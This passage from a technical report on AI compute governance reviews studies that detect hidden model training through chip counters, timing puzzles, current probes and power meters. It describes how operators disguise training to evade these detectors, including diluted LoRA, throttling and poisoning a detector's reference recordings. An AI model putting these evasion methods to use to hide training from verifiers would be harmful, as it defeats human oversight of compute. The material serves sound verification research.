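Precision would be lower in most data centres because training would make up a smaller share of the windows. The recall, precision and false-positive rate together imply that more than half of the test windows came from training, and the share would be far smaller at a site that mostly serves customers. The false-positive rate does not depend on that share. One in every 33 permitted windows is wrongly flagged, which would produce many wrong flags across a large fleet.

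When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the fitting, the detector was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model. This is higher than the main result, perhaps because the fitting data included the same programs running on other chips. Variety in the fitting data mattered. A detector fitted only to one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, while accuracy stayed above 90% when a detector was fitted to one data-centre chip and tested on another.

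The largest gap is inference for many simultaneous users, which a permitted data centre runs for most of the day. Rahman and Tajdari list it among the workloads they did not test, so their results don't show whether the false-positive rate would stay at 3% for this workload. They also did not test any reinforcement learning.

The features may also suit reinforcement learning less well than ordinary training. Their longest comparison over time spans 20 seconds, and the longest window tested in a separate comparison was two minutes, while the runs in the previous section updated their weights every 4.4 to 22 minutes. The detector could not observe that cycle, so it would have to recognise a trainer chip by the rhythm of the smaller batches within one update. That seems plausible, since the chip does much the same work then as in any other training, but a generator chip runs no backward pass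 for the detector to find.

### Disguised training

Earlier detectors had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had systematically tested them against someone trying to evade them. Rahman and Tajdari did this in five rounds. In each round they designed disguises that exploited the current detector's weaknesses, then refitted the detector with examples of those disguises.

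In the first round, the evader manipulated the chip's utilization. In the second, the evader reduced memory use or imitated other kinds of work, and in the third, disguised training as inference. Rahman and Tajdari responded to the third round by adding features for total energy and for the link between power and memory, reasoning that training cannot avoid its extra energy use. In the fourth round, the evader combined earlier disguises and spread training over several chips. In the fifth, the evader knew how the detector worked.

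The detector found every disguise from the first four rounds once it had seen examples of it, which is a weak test because a real operator would use something new. The held-out test is more informative. It fits the detector to undisguised work and to the other disguises, then tests it on the one it has not seen. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 20 families of disguise, which fall into these classes:

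| Class of disguise | Families | Detection before any refitting | Detection when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated utilization | 6 | 0–96% | 59.1–100% |
| Reduced memory use | 1 | 18% | 98.2% |
| Imitation of other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99.1–100% |
| Training presented as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87.3–100% |
| Combined disguises | 2 | 19–100% | 97.6–100% |
| Training spread over several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
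| Diluted full fine-tuning, detector known | 1 | not tested | 87.4% |
| Diluted LoRA, detector known | 1 | not tested | 42.6% |

The table gives the average for each family, and some families contain several variants. "Diluted" means the operator mixes training with a larger amount of inference.

The first column of percentages shows that a detector trained without disguised workloads missed every window of one disguise, despite excellent results on undisguised work. Training on some disguises helped it recognise others. Its average detection rate on held-out disguises rose to 95.2% when the evader did not know the detector, and to 92.2% over all 20 families.

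These averages weight each family equally, but an operator would look for the one that works best. The lowest rates are therefore more relevant. They are 59.1% when the operator does not know the detector and 42.6% when it does. The disguise that produced the 59.1% rate also slows training, because it keeps the chip far from fully busy.

Training on several chips was much harder to hide. The chips have to exchange data as they train, which gives the detector more evidence, and it detected at least 99.6% of this training in every family. Rahman and Tajdari consider this the more important case, because frontier models are too large to train on one chip. This is true of full training, for which the 70-billion-parameter example in the previous section needs 1,260 GB, more than six B200 chips hold. With LoRA, the same model needs about 144 GB plus working memory, which might fit on one B200.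 LoRA, the method that most reduces the need for several chips, was also the hardest for the detector to recognise.

How much the 42.6% matters depends on whether the operator would know the detector. Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That may be fair for a company that rents chips, but between states, the operator might normally know the detector. A government is unlikely to accept a foreign monitoring program in its data centres without inspecting it, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want such systems to be open source so that both sides can check them for back doors. The verifier might still keep the fitted detector secret, but relying on that would be unwise.

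Even the 42.6% detection rate is about fourteen times the 3.06% false-positive rate. If the misses were scattered at random, a verifier who watched for longer would soon see far more flags than honest work would produce. But the 42.6% is an average over only three variants, and the detector could almost always miss one of them. Watching for longer would not help against that variant. The detection rates also have no matching false-positive rates, as the 3.06% comes from a separate test on the whole collection.

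Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution is too expensive at frontier scale. They tested up to twenty times as much inference as training, which would require roughly twenty times the chip time if the inference were useless. But an operator with paying customers has useful inference to run, and a reinforcement learning run also needs its own, roughly 3 to 30 hours of generation for each hour of training by the estimates in the previous section. Systems with shared chips normally do each update in one stretch, often long enough to fill a whole window, which helps the verifier. An operator would have to reorganise the run to avoid this, and the published tests do not measure what that would cost.

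The disguises also all used PyTorch, the standard software for training models, and none used custom low-level chip programs, which a capable state could write. The detection rates for unseen disguises may therefore overstate how often a verifier would catch such an opponent. A verifier with more than nine counters, however, could do better.

### What memory signals can show

The amount of memory in use reveals little by itself, but its growth can reveal more. A training job typically allocates memory for gradients and optimizer state during its first steps, and then its memory use levels off. In the fifth round, after an evader had learned to hide this growth, Rahman and Tajdari added features for the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds and for the time it took to level off. These features help only if the verifier sees the job begin. On chips that alternate between rollouts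 and updates, memory use may also change at every switch, but those switches are usually minutes apart.

Memory traffic differs more clearly between decode and an optimizer update. In decode, the chip reads all the weights at each step and writes only a small record of the new tokens. In an update, it reads the gradient, the 32-bit master copy and two running averages for each weight, 16 bytes in total. It then writes a new master copy, new averages and a new 16-bit working copy, 14 bytes in total. For a 70-billion-parameter model shaped like Llama 3 70B, this gives the following amounts, added up over all the chips that hold the model:

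| Step | Read from memory | Written to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, 100 conversations | 140 GB plus stored conversations | about 0.03 GB |
| Optimizer update | 1,120 GB | 980 GB |

Decode reads thousands of times more data from memory than it writes, while a weight update reads and writes nearly equal amounts. A fast enough meter that measured reads and writes separately would show this difference clearly. Sixteen H100s can together move about 54,000 GB a second, so the 2,100 GB of an update could pass in 0.04 seconds. The memory-activity counter that Rahman and Tajdari used does not separate reads from writes, and one sample a second can easily blur such a short event into the work around it. The backward pass lasts much longer, but its traffic looks more like that of prefill.

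If an operator keeps the optimizer state in the server's main memory, as Yao and He did, the verifier can look for a longer signal on the PCIe bus instead. Their update took 12 seconds. Such updates send more data over the bus, and two of the nine counters measure that traffic.

The tools that programmers use to find slow code already include more detailed counters. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used these counters to check a model's size during inference. Decode has to read the weights, so the number of bytes loaded is an indication of the model's size. *Wave*'s code, in the sept-usc repository, tests claimed sizes 25% below or above the true one on three Nvidia chips. The code also tests a provider that splits up the model's layers to make the model look smaller.

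According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters. They also report that it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. This slowdown rules out continuous use, but a verifier could check short samples. A check of model size could catch an operator running a much larger model than it declared. It could not detect reinforcement learning on a permitted model, because updating the weights does not change their number.

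A monitor on the path between the processor and its memory could reveal more without this delay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) mentions proposals for small chips in the memory package that monitor its traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest a device that plugs into a spare slot in the server and reads the AI chip's memory directly, which Nvidia's hardware supports.

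Such monitors could find evidence of reinforcement learning on generator chips as well. Each weight synchronization overwrites the same region of memory, which rarely happens on a chip that serves customers. A device that can read the memory could also compare the weights with those of the approved model, much as Shavit's saved copies would allow.

Both kinds of monitor remain proposals. Petrie and Aarne warn that the plug-in device's readings would pass through several server components, where a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify them. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which encrypts a customer's work to hide it from the machine's owner, currently blocks all direct reading by other devices.

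### Measuring a chip without trusting it

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Saleh Monfared and three colleagues try to avoid using any of the chip's own readings. They assume that the operator may have altered both the server and the chip. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took. Other work on the chip competes for the same resources and delays the answer.

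They built four kinds of puzzle, each of which depends on a different part of the chip. The first is a search for an input whose hash, a scrambled summary that nobody can predict, falls below a target. If a fraction p of inputs succeed and the chip tries R inputs a second, then

average time to a solution = 1 / (R × p)

Running another program on the chip lowers R, which raises the average time to a solution. Individual solution times vary widely because finding a solution depends on chance, so Monfared and colleagues recommend collecting about 20 or more solutions before drawing a conclusion. They ran this puzzle on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip. A language model with 1.1 billion parameters running on the same chip delayed the solutions moderately, and one with 7 billion parameters delayed them more.

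The second puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so the chip cannot work on the steps in parallel. The chain takes nearly the same time on every run, so a delay stands out after fewer attempts. The third puzzle is to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which uses the same circuits as most of the arithmetic in AI. The verifier can check the answer by multiplying the matrices by a random vector, without repeating the full multiplication. Each check exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, so five checks miss at most one wrong answer in 32. On an H100, larger language models again caused longer delays.

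The fourth puzzle tests memory. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data that the operator cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it requests a calculation that needs this data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over the slower PCIe bus. In 550 tests, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, enough to separate the two cases easily. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the random data, so part of the data spilled into main memory and the answer came late.

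All the competing workloads in these experiments were inference. The puzzles can indicate that a chip is busy, but nothing in the results suggests that the delays would differ between training and serving customers. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure false-positive and false-negative rates. They present the puzzles as rough indicators of activity, which seems right.

The memory test could be useful for restricting what a chip can run. On an H100 with 80 GB, it leaves 20 GB for everything else. A verifier could in principle choose how much memory the test occupies so that the rest is enough to serve a model but not to train it. This works best when the training state has to stay on the chip, but LoRA adds very little training state, and an operator can keep the state for full training in the server. The restriction would also hinder an honest operator, which needs spare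 memory to store its customers' conversations. The test seems better suited to chips that should be idle or that run only small models.

The first three puzzles compete with inference for the processor, raise power use and slow the service if they run continuously. The memory test had a negligible effect on speed and power because it runs only occasionally. However, Monfared and colleagues can use it to identify only the model of chip that answered, not the individual chip. Another chip of the same model could answer instead, so the verifier would still need a reliable count of the operator's hardware.

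### Readings that nobody can forge

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the verifier receiving true readings. An operator that can change the readings doesn't need to disguise its training, because it can send readings from permitted inference instead, and a detector with 98.2% accuracy would then detect nothing unusual.

A cloud provider that monitors its customers already comes close to meeting this condition, but a state that owns its data centres can replace the software, the firmware and eventually the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that would be necessary in that case:

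- The monitor must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign each reading with a key that the operator cannot extract. The signature must also cover a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot send an old recording again.
- The chip must check at start-up that the monitoring program is the agreed one, since an altered program could label everything as inference.

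An independent power meter would help to check the chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected one to a desktop computer for 49 of their workloads. For undisguised work, each extra watt in the chip's reading corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Several disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work hard, which raised the power used outside the AI chip from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts, a change that the chip's counters could not show. The meter would expose careless forgery, but an operator that knew about it could match the false readings to the real power use.

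Current chips do not meet the three conditions when the operator controls them. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the server can reset, suppress or forge its counters. Confidential computing offers some protection, but researchers have broken it, and Nvidia states that it does not cover advanced physical attacks. Many chips check the manufacturer's signature on their firmware when they start, but Petrie and Aarne point out that physical attacks can defeat this check too.

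*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the most developed proposal, which adds a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor would have access to all the data and instructions that pass, and would encrypt and sign its reports. A sealed enclosure would protect both processors and the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that reveals tampering afterwards is sufficient for verification, because an operator could not open large numbers of devices unnoticed. Ansari also argues for this standard, which resembles the approach of nuclear inspectors, over trying to make hardware that no state can break.

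Another design spreads the protection across the chip in many small blocks, each of which checks whether the chip has permission to run. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space is evidently not the main obstacle. However, each block would be physically exposed. The guarantee processor has only one boundary to defend, but it is a single point of failure.

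As of April 2026, Ansari found no working prototype of secure metering on an AI chip and judged that the idea still needed research and development. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considered it the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. This option could suit domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate.

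Estimates of how long better hardware would take are similar. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have it. Scher and Thiergart expected a secure processor that can classify a chip's work to be two to five years away. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when a manufacturer starts work, to displace older ones in frontier development. Adding devices to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card, would be faster but would give an attacker more opportunity to separate the device from the chip. Baker and colleagues warned that an agreement might require replacing insecure chips altogether.

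A finished device would still have to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a processor for hidden changes made during design or manufacture. The survey found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable state, and software updates cannot repair such changes once the processor is in use. So as of 2026, a cloud provider can use Rahman and Tajdari's method on its customers, but a treaty inspectorate cannot yet rely on it in a state's own data centres.

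## Laboratory tests with current probes outside the chip

A verifier that can't trust a chip's readings can instead measure the electric current flowing into the chip. The current rises and falls many times a second as the chip switches between kinds of work, and an operator can't change it by editing a log. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether a verifier can recognise hidden training this way, both by measuring an Nvidia H200 at the company Amodo Design. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September), tried to determine whether the chip was training, while Kimpson (November) tried to detect any work its operator had not declared.

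### Reading current from the supply cable

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wound wire that closes around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the coil proportional to how fast the current is changing. Adding up this voltage over time recovers how the current varied. The coil doesn't touch the conductor, and using it doesn't require cutting the cable or running software on the chip.

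A coil of this kind responds to changes in current but not to its steady level, so it can't measure how much energy a chip uses in total. A verifier would need another meter to check for the extra energy of a backward pass. The probe's advantage is speed. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe covers 34 Hz to 30 MHz, and they took almost 10 million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari read the chip's own counters once a second. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes another external power meter, the manufacturers' software typically returns averages and updates slowly, although Nvidia added instantaneous readings in 2023.

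An operator can mislead the probe only by changing what the chip does, which usually slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the verifier needs physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site, and that the probe needs protection against tampering.

The H200 in these tests is a card with its own supply cable. Kimpson notes that the probe misses the current the card draws through its server slot. In many large clusters, eight chips sit on a shared board that supplies their power, so the verifier would need another place to measure each chip's current.

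### Recognising training on seventeen models

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. They reloaded the model before each recording so that earlier work on the chip could not affect the result. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and an idle chip.

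The detector is a two-stage random forest like the one Rahman and Tajdari used. Most of its 30 features describe how fluctuations in the current divide between low and high frequencies. Others describe the signal's rhythm, such as how often it repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp fitted the detector to some of the models and tested it on the rest. It classified 97% of the recordings correctly, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still 95% when they kept only one reading in 256. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of AI work differed most clearly below 200 Hz, so a verifier could use much slower and cheaper recording equipment.

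This is good evidence that the method carries over to new models of similar size on the same chip. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in a data centre, because the inference recordings contain prefill but no decode.

### The power dip from an optimizer update

The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognise. The forward and backward passes do a lot of arithmetic and draw a fairly even current. The update does little arithmetic for each byte it moves, so the chip spends most of this time waiting for memory and its power draw briefly drops.

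Gargiulo and Kulp measure the depth of this dip by comparing the quietest moment in a recording with its typical level:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current) / (median current)

Here "current" means the strength of the fluctuations, measured every half millisecond. If the lowest average is 32% of the median, the depth is 0.68, which is about the median depth for the diluted LoRA recordings. An idle or slowed chip can produce a dip too, so the test also requires more than half of the signal's power during the dip to lie below 10,000 Hz. This was true of updates but not of idle periods.

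They developed this test because of one disguise in another 680 recordings, in which the operator tried to make training look like inference. These recordings cover four types of disguise on each of the 17 models. The detection ranges below are 95% intervals for the average over the 17 models. The throughput losses are relative to ordinary full fine-tuning and cover the four models with reported speeds.

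| Disguise | Detection, fitted only to ordinary work | Detection, disguise held out | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update split into parts | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Full training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the dip test | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

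Diluted LoRA was hard for the forest to detect because the update took up only about 1% of each recording. The forest's features describe the full five-second recording, so they average out such a short event. The dip test picks out the quietest moment, so it finds the update even when inference surrounds it.

The improvement to at least 98% is impressive, but Gargiulo and Kulp had already seen the diluted LoRA disguise and designed the dip test to find it, even though the forest had not been trained on it. They also set the threshold so that the test would not add any false flags on the ordinary recordings. When they instead set it on some of those recordings and checked it on the others, the false-positive rate rose by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the detector. They did not test an operator that knew about the dip test.

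The 69% loss of throughput means that a run takes more than three times as long. LoRA is normally faster than full fine-tuning, so the loss comes from the decoy inference mixed in with the training. The loss would be smaller in reinforcement learning if rollouts could replace some of the decoys.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

Kimpson's detector, a signature check, is trained only on declared work. The data are 23.4 hours of current recorded during 62 runs on one chip, all with the same very small model (168 million parameters). Gargiulo and Kulp recorded about a tenth as much, but used 17 models.

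The detector is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees splits the declared windows at random values of random features until every window is on its own. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to isolate, while an unusual one takes few. The standard score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number one would expect for a data set of that size. A higher score means that the window looks less like declared work.

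The reference recordings have two parts. The trees learn from the first part, which Kimpson calls the fit, with 680 windows of decode, prefill and idle time. Kimpson used the second part, the threshold set, with 340 windows of decode and idle time, to decide how high a score must be to count as suspicious. He set the threshold at 0.629 so that about 5% of the windows in the threshold set would exceed it.

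The tests used five classes of disguise to hide training. In two, training alternated with inference or ran beside it on the same chip. The other three changed the timing of training, padded it or capped its power. The signature check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those in every class of disguise, although the detector had been given no examples of training.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor on a separate day of recordings, in which short episodes of training interrupted declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, but it was already in alarm when 47 of them began. Kimpson counted these 47 as detected because the monitor was mostly quiet between episodes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the episodes that set off a new alarm.

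The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, though a test that short cannot rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. The test day included no prefill, so the false-alarm rate for prefill on new data is unknown.

The margin between declared and hidden work was thin. The hardest disguise to detect was a run in which training and inference shared the chip simultaneously, with training at full speed. Its lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson recalculated the threshold from different combinations of the recordings, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641. Even at the highest of these thresholds, the check would have flagged every window of this run, but the margin for detecting a more carefully designed disguise is small.

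Declared work also has to look much the same from one day to the next. In recordings of decode from several days, the check flagged 5 of 850 windows, each the first in its run. But when Kimpson used a short reference from a single day, the check flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. A verifier therefore needs reference recordings from several sessions.

Efficiency software could increase the number of recordings needed. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered chips' clock speeds during reinforcement learning. The best settings cut the chips' energy use per training token by up to 28% while reducing throughput by less than 2%. A permitted service that adjusted its clock speeds similarly would also change the current its chips draw, so the verifier would probably have to record the service's work at each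 setting.

### Loud and silent failures

Incomplete reference recordings will most likely cause many false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When Kimpson left out prefill, the check flagged every prefill window. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can see at once that something is wrong.

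A silent failure is more dangerous because the monitor seems to work. This can happen when a type of declared work is in the threshold set but not in the fit. When Kimpson fitted the detector only to decode, idle time scored high, and including it in the threshold set raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed every window in which training ran beside inference and flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It raised no more alarms on declared work than a sound monitor.

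An operator could also corrupt the reference by training while the verifier records it. A little training is enough if it ends up in the threshold set. With 340 clean windows and a limit of 5%, about 17 windows lie above the threshold. When Kimpson added 18 training windows, they made up just over 5% of the set, so the threshold rose to the level of training and detection of the hardest disguise fell to zero. The windows start five seconds apart, so 18 of them cover about 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording.

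Training windows in the fit data have a different effect, because the trees learn to treat training as normal. With 50 such windows, or 7% of the fit data, the check flagged no part of an unseen full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all LoRA training. Detection of the hardest disguise was less affected, and its median rate reached zero only when training made up 60% of the fit data.

Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that it sets off an alarm. This would reveal the failure that occurs when the threshold set includes idle time, because that monitor missed almost all training. It would not reveal the 18 corrupt windows, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.66% of undisguised training. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble declared work as closely as disguised training does. Inspectors also need examples of hidden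 training to test the signature check, even though the check doesn't need to learn from them.

Verifiers also have to control the reference recordings. Kimpson's recordings were genuine by design, but a real verifier would have to make sure that the operator could not train during the session. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare a warhead with a template and the hard part is establishing that the template is genuine. A few supervised sessions are easier to secure than months of operation, but the verifier still has to know what is running on a chip that the operator controls.

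### What an alarm means in each design

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier raises an alarm when the current looks like training, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's signature check means only that the current does not look like declared work. In Kimpson's tests, the check was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms were correct because the work was undeclared, but they do not indicate that anyone trained a model. The check's score does not distinguish training from non-AI work either, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored in the same range. The check even flagged every window of a run that computed updates and then discarded them.

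Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A classifier's alarm is closer to an accusation, so a false one may do more damage. The classifier needs examples of training, permitted inference and other work, and the hardened version also needs examples of disguised workloads. In principle, these examples can come from other chips and models. The signature check instead needs recordings of every declared workload, which Kimpson made on the monitored chip itself.

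To see how well a published classifier transfers, Kimpson fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, following their method, and applied them to the new data. The figures give the share of windows that each forest labelled as training:

| Kimpson's recordings | Forest fitted without disguises | Forest fitted with disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
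| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, hardest run | 0% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, two other runs | 100% | 100% |

Both forests classified decode correctly, which is encouraging because Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include it. But the forest trained on disguised recordings flagged all permitted prefill, and the other missed the hardest disguise. Diluted training, one of the disguises, consists largely of prefill, so a forest trained to flag it may also flag prefill alone. The forest trained on disguised recordings would be almost useless in a data centre that processes long documents for its customers.

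Kimpson's equipment recorded at a lower rate than the original equipment and without the same filtering. The refitted detector reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with the 97% they reported. Some of the errors may therefore come from the equipment. However, a treaty inspectorate would probably face similar differences between sites, and the fitting process gave no sign of either failure.

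A classifier performs much better when the verifier can fit it using data from the monitored chip. Kimpson fitted one to examples of the declared work, training and disguises, and it detected all training that ran beside inference. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode windows on the test day, compared with 0.6% for the signature check. Its weakness was an extremely low threshold. If the first stage classified a window as AI work, one vote from the 500 trees was enough to label it as training, so small changes in declared work could alter the result.

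### When no update falls within the window

Both studies count a window as training only if it contains a complete optimizer update. This is sensible for fine-tuning, where updates are frequent. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their batches so that every five-second recording would contain at least one full cycle, whenever it began. For Qwen3-14B, a cycle took 1.24 seconds, so each recording contained at least three updates.

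Neither study tested reinforcement learning, where the interval can be hundreds of times longer. If one update takes d seconds and the next begins T seconds after it did, the share of windows of length W that contain a complete update is

share = (W − d) / T

as long as W is longer than d and shorter than T. If W is shorter than d, the share is zero.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives step times for chips that appear to alternate between the two jobs. In its longer reinforcement learning stage, the median step took 462 seconds with a model of 8 billion parameters, including 373 seconds of generation, and 889 seconds with one of 30 billion, including 770 seconds of generation. The table's figures are based on the assumption of one update per step and, for these two runs, leave out the length of the update, so their shares are upper limits.

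| Chips | Time between updates | Share of 5-second windows with an update | Share of 60-second windows with an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp, Qwen3-14B | 1.24 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 8 billion | 462 seconds | 1.1% | 13% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, 30 billion | 889 seconds | 0.6% | 7% |
| Yao and He, trainer chips | 1,344 seconds | 0% | 3.6% |
| Any generator chip | no updates | 0% | 0% |

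A brief inspection would therefore probably miss the update on an alternating chip. A probe that recorded continuously would capture it, but most of the training would still fall into windows that don't contain an update. In the run with 8 billion parameters, each step spent about 89 seconds on work other than generation. That is about 18 five-second windows, at most one of which would contain the complete update. The published detection rates don't apply to the other windows.

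The dip test could also miss slow updates, because it compares the quietest moment of a recording with the median of the same recording. In Yao and He's run the update took about 12 seconds, so a five-second recording could fall entirely within it. The median would then be low as well, and the calculated dip could almost disappear. Their optimizer also performs matrix multiplications on the chip during the update, which may keep the power from falling as far as it did in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. Longer recordings might fix the problem with the median, but would not necessarily make up for a smaller drop in power.

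A detector might instead recognise the backward pass. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from AI chips, reports that the backward pass in fine-tuning lasts longer than the forward pass and varies more in power. Serving has a different pattern, with repeated swings between prefill and decode. These differences could be enough to identify training between updates, but the passes can be much longer than in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp trained on texts of 512 tokens, while Yao and He used texts of up to 131,072 tokens. In one of the configurations Yao and He tested, a single round of forward and backward passes took 13 to 16 seconds, so a five-second window would contain only part of one round and show no repeating rhythm.

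The signature check seems better suited to this case because it doesn't have to recognise an update. Backward passes are not declared work, so a check that flags undeclared prefill would probably flag them too. This is still a prediction, since Kimpson's results also come from windows with complete updates. The outcome may depend on how training and generation share the chip. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every chip switches between inference and training, so each period contains only one kind of work. *CTRL* (2026) describes one that runs both at the same time on every chip, which kept four H100s active 96% of the time, compared with 83% when each job had two chips to itself. Running both at once is an ordinary way to use hardware efficiently, but it resembles the disguise that came closest to declared work in Kimpson's tests.

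Chips that only train can also be idle for long periods. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning run for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 8 machines for training and 20 for generation, with eight chips in each. The trainers spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the trainers drew an average of 130 to 220 watts, while the generators drew about 600. A signature check that had learned to classify idle time as declared work would, correctly, raise no alarm during most of the waiting. It could detect training only in the remaining quarter of the time.

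Longer recordings would not help on generator chips, whose work Morrison and colleagues describe as functionally identical to large-scale inference. In the Olmo run, 160 of the 224 chips were generators. If the operator has declared the same model and kind of service, a signature check that works correctly should accept their work. A check whose reference covers only a narrow range of customer traffic might flag rollouts because their load differs, but it would then also flag a large batch of problems from a customer.

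Weight synchronization might still be visible on a generator chip, but it can be very short. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured 19 milliseconds to send 27 GB of weights between chips over a fast connection, about as long as the 20-millisecond average in the dip test. The current might dip if generation pauses, but neither probe study looked for this. A short pause in customer traffic might look similar.

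A verifier could still find the run by placing probes on enough chips to include a trainer. In Reflection AI's largest configuration, 1,920 of 10,496 chips were trainers. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all generators is about 0.817^n, so with 15 probes there is a 95% chance that at least one would be on a trainer. This assumes that the trainers are among the chips the verifier can choose from, not in an undeclared building.

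## Calculations and simulations of power metering

A power meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole building works without access to the chips, and a verifier that owns the meter doesn't have to trust the operator's readings. Two papers from October 2026, by the same three researchers, assess such meters. One uses measurements from a single type of chip to calculate how much undeclared computation a reading leaves possible, and finds that a meter limits it only weakly. The other simulates a data centre's power draw and finds that, in the simulation, ordinary large-scale training produces a rhythm that is easy to detect.

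### How much hidden work a reading allows

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide a chip's energy use into two parts:

energy = cost per operation × number of operations + overhead

The overhead is the energy the chip uses whether or not it computes, for example through leakage currents and cooling. A verifier can't calculate the number of operations just by subtracting the overhead and dividing by the energy per operation, because the operator controls the energy per operation. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, Kimpson and colleagues found that the number format using the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one using the least. The numbers being multiplied changed the energy per operation by a further factor of up to 1.88, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors.

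Voltage also matters, but their system did not let them vary it, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5. Measurements by Sharma and colleagues suggest this is a reasonable guess. On 32 H100s that alternated between rollouts and training, lowering the clock speed, which usually also lowers the voltage, cut energy per training token by 27% and throughput by 6%. The default setting therefore used 1.36 times as much energy for the same work.

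Suppose the operator declares D operations and secretly runs H more. Then

E = a × D + b × H + O

where E is the energy on the meter, a and b are the costs per declared and hidden operation, and O is the overhead. Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if E exceeds the most that honest work could use, a_max × D + O_max. An operator that keeps a and O at their lowest values can spend the difference on hidden work:

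H ≤ [(a_max − a_min) × D + (O_max − O_min)] / b_min

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. Let C be the number of operations the chip could perform in the same period in the declared number format, and f = D/C the fraction that the declared work takes up. Then

H ≤ (1 − f) × g × C

where g is how many times faster the chip runs in the format of the hidden work. More declared work gives the operator more energy to hide behind but less time. The bound, β, is the largest H/C that satisfies both limits, at whichever f suits the operator best.

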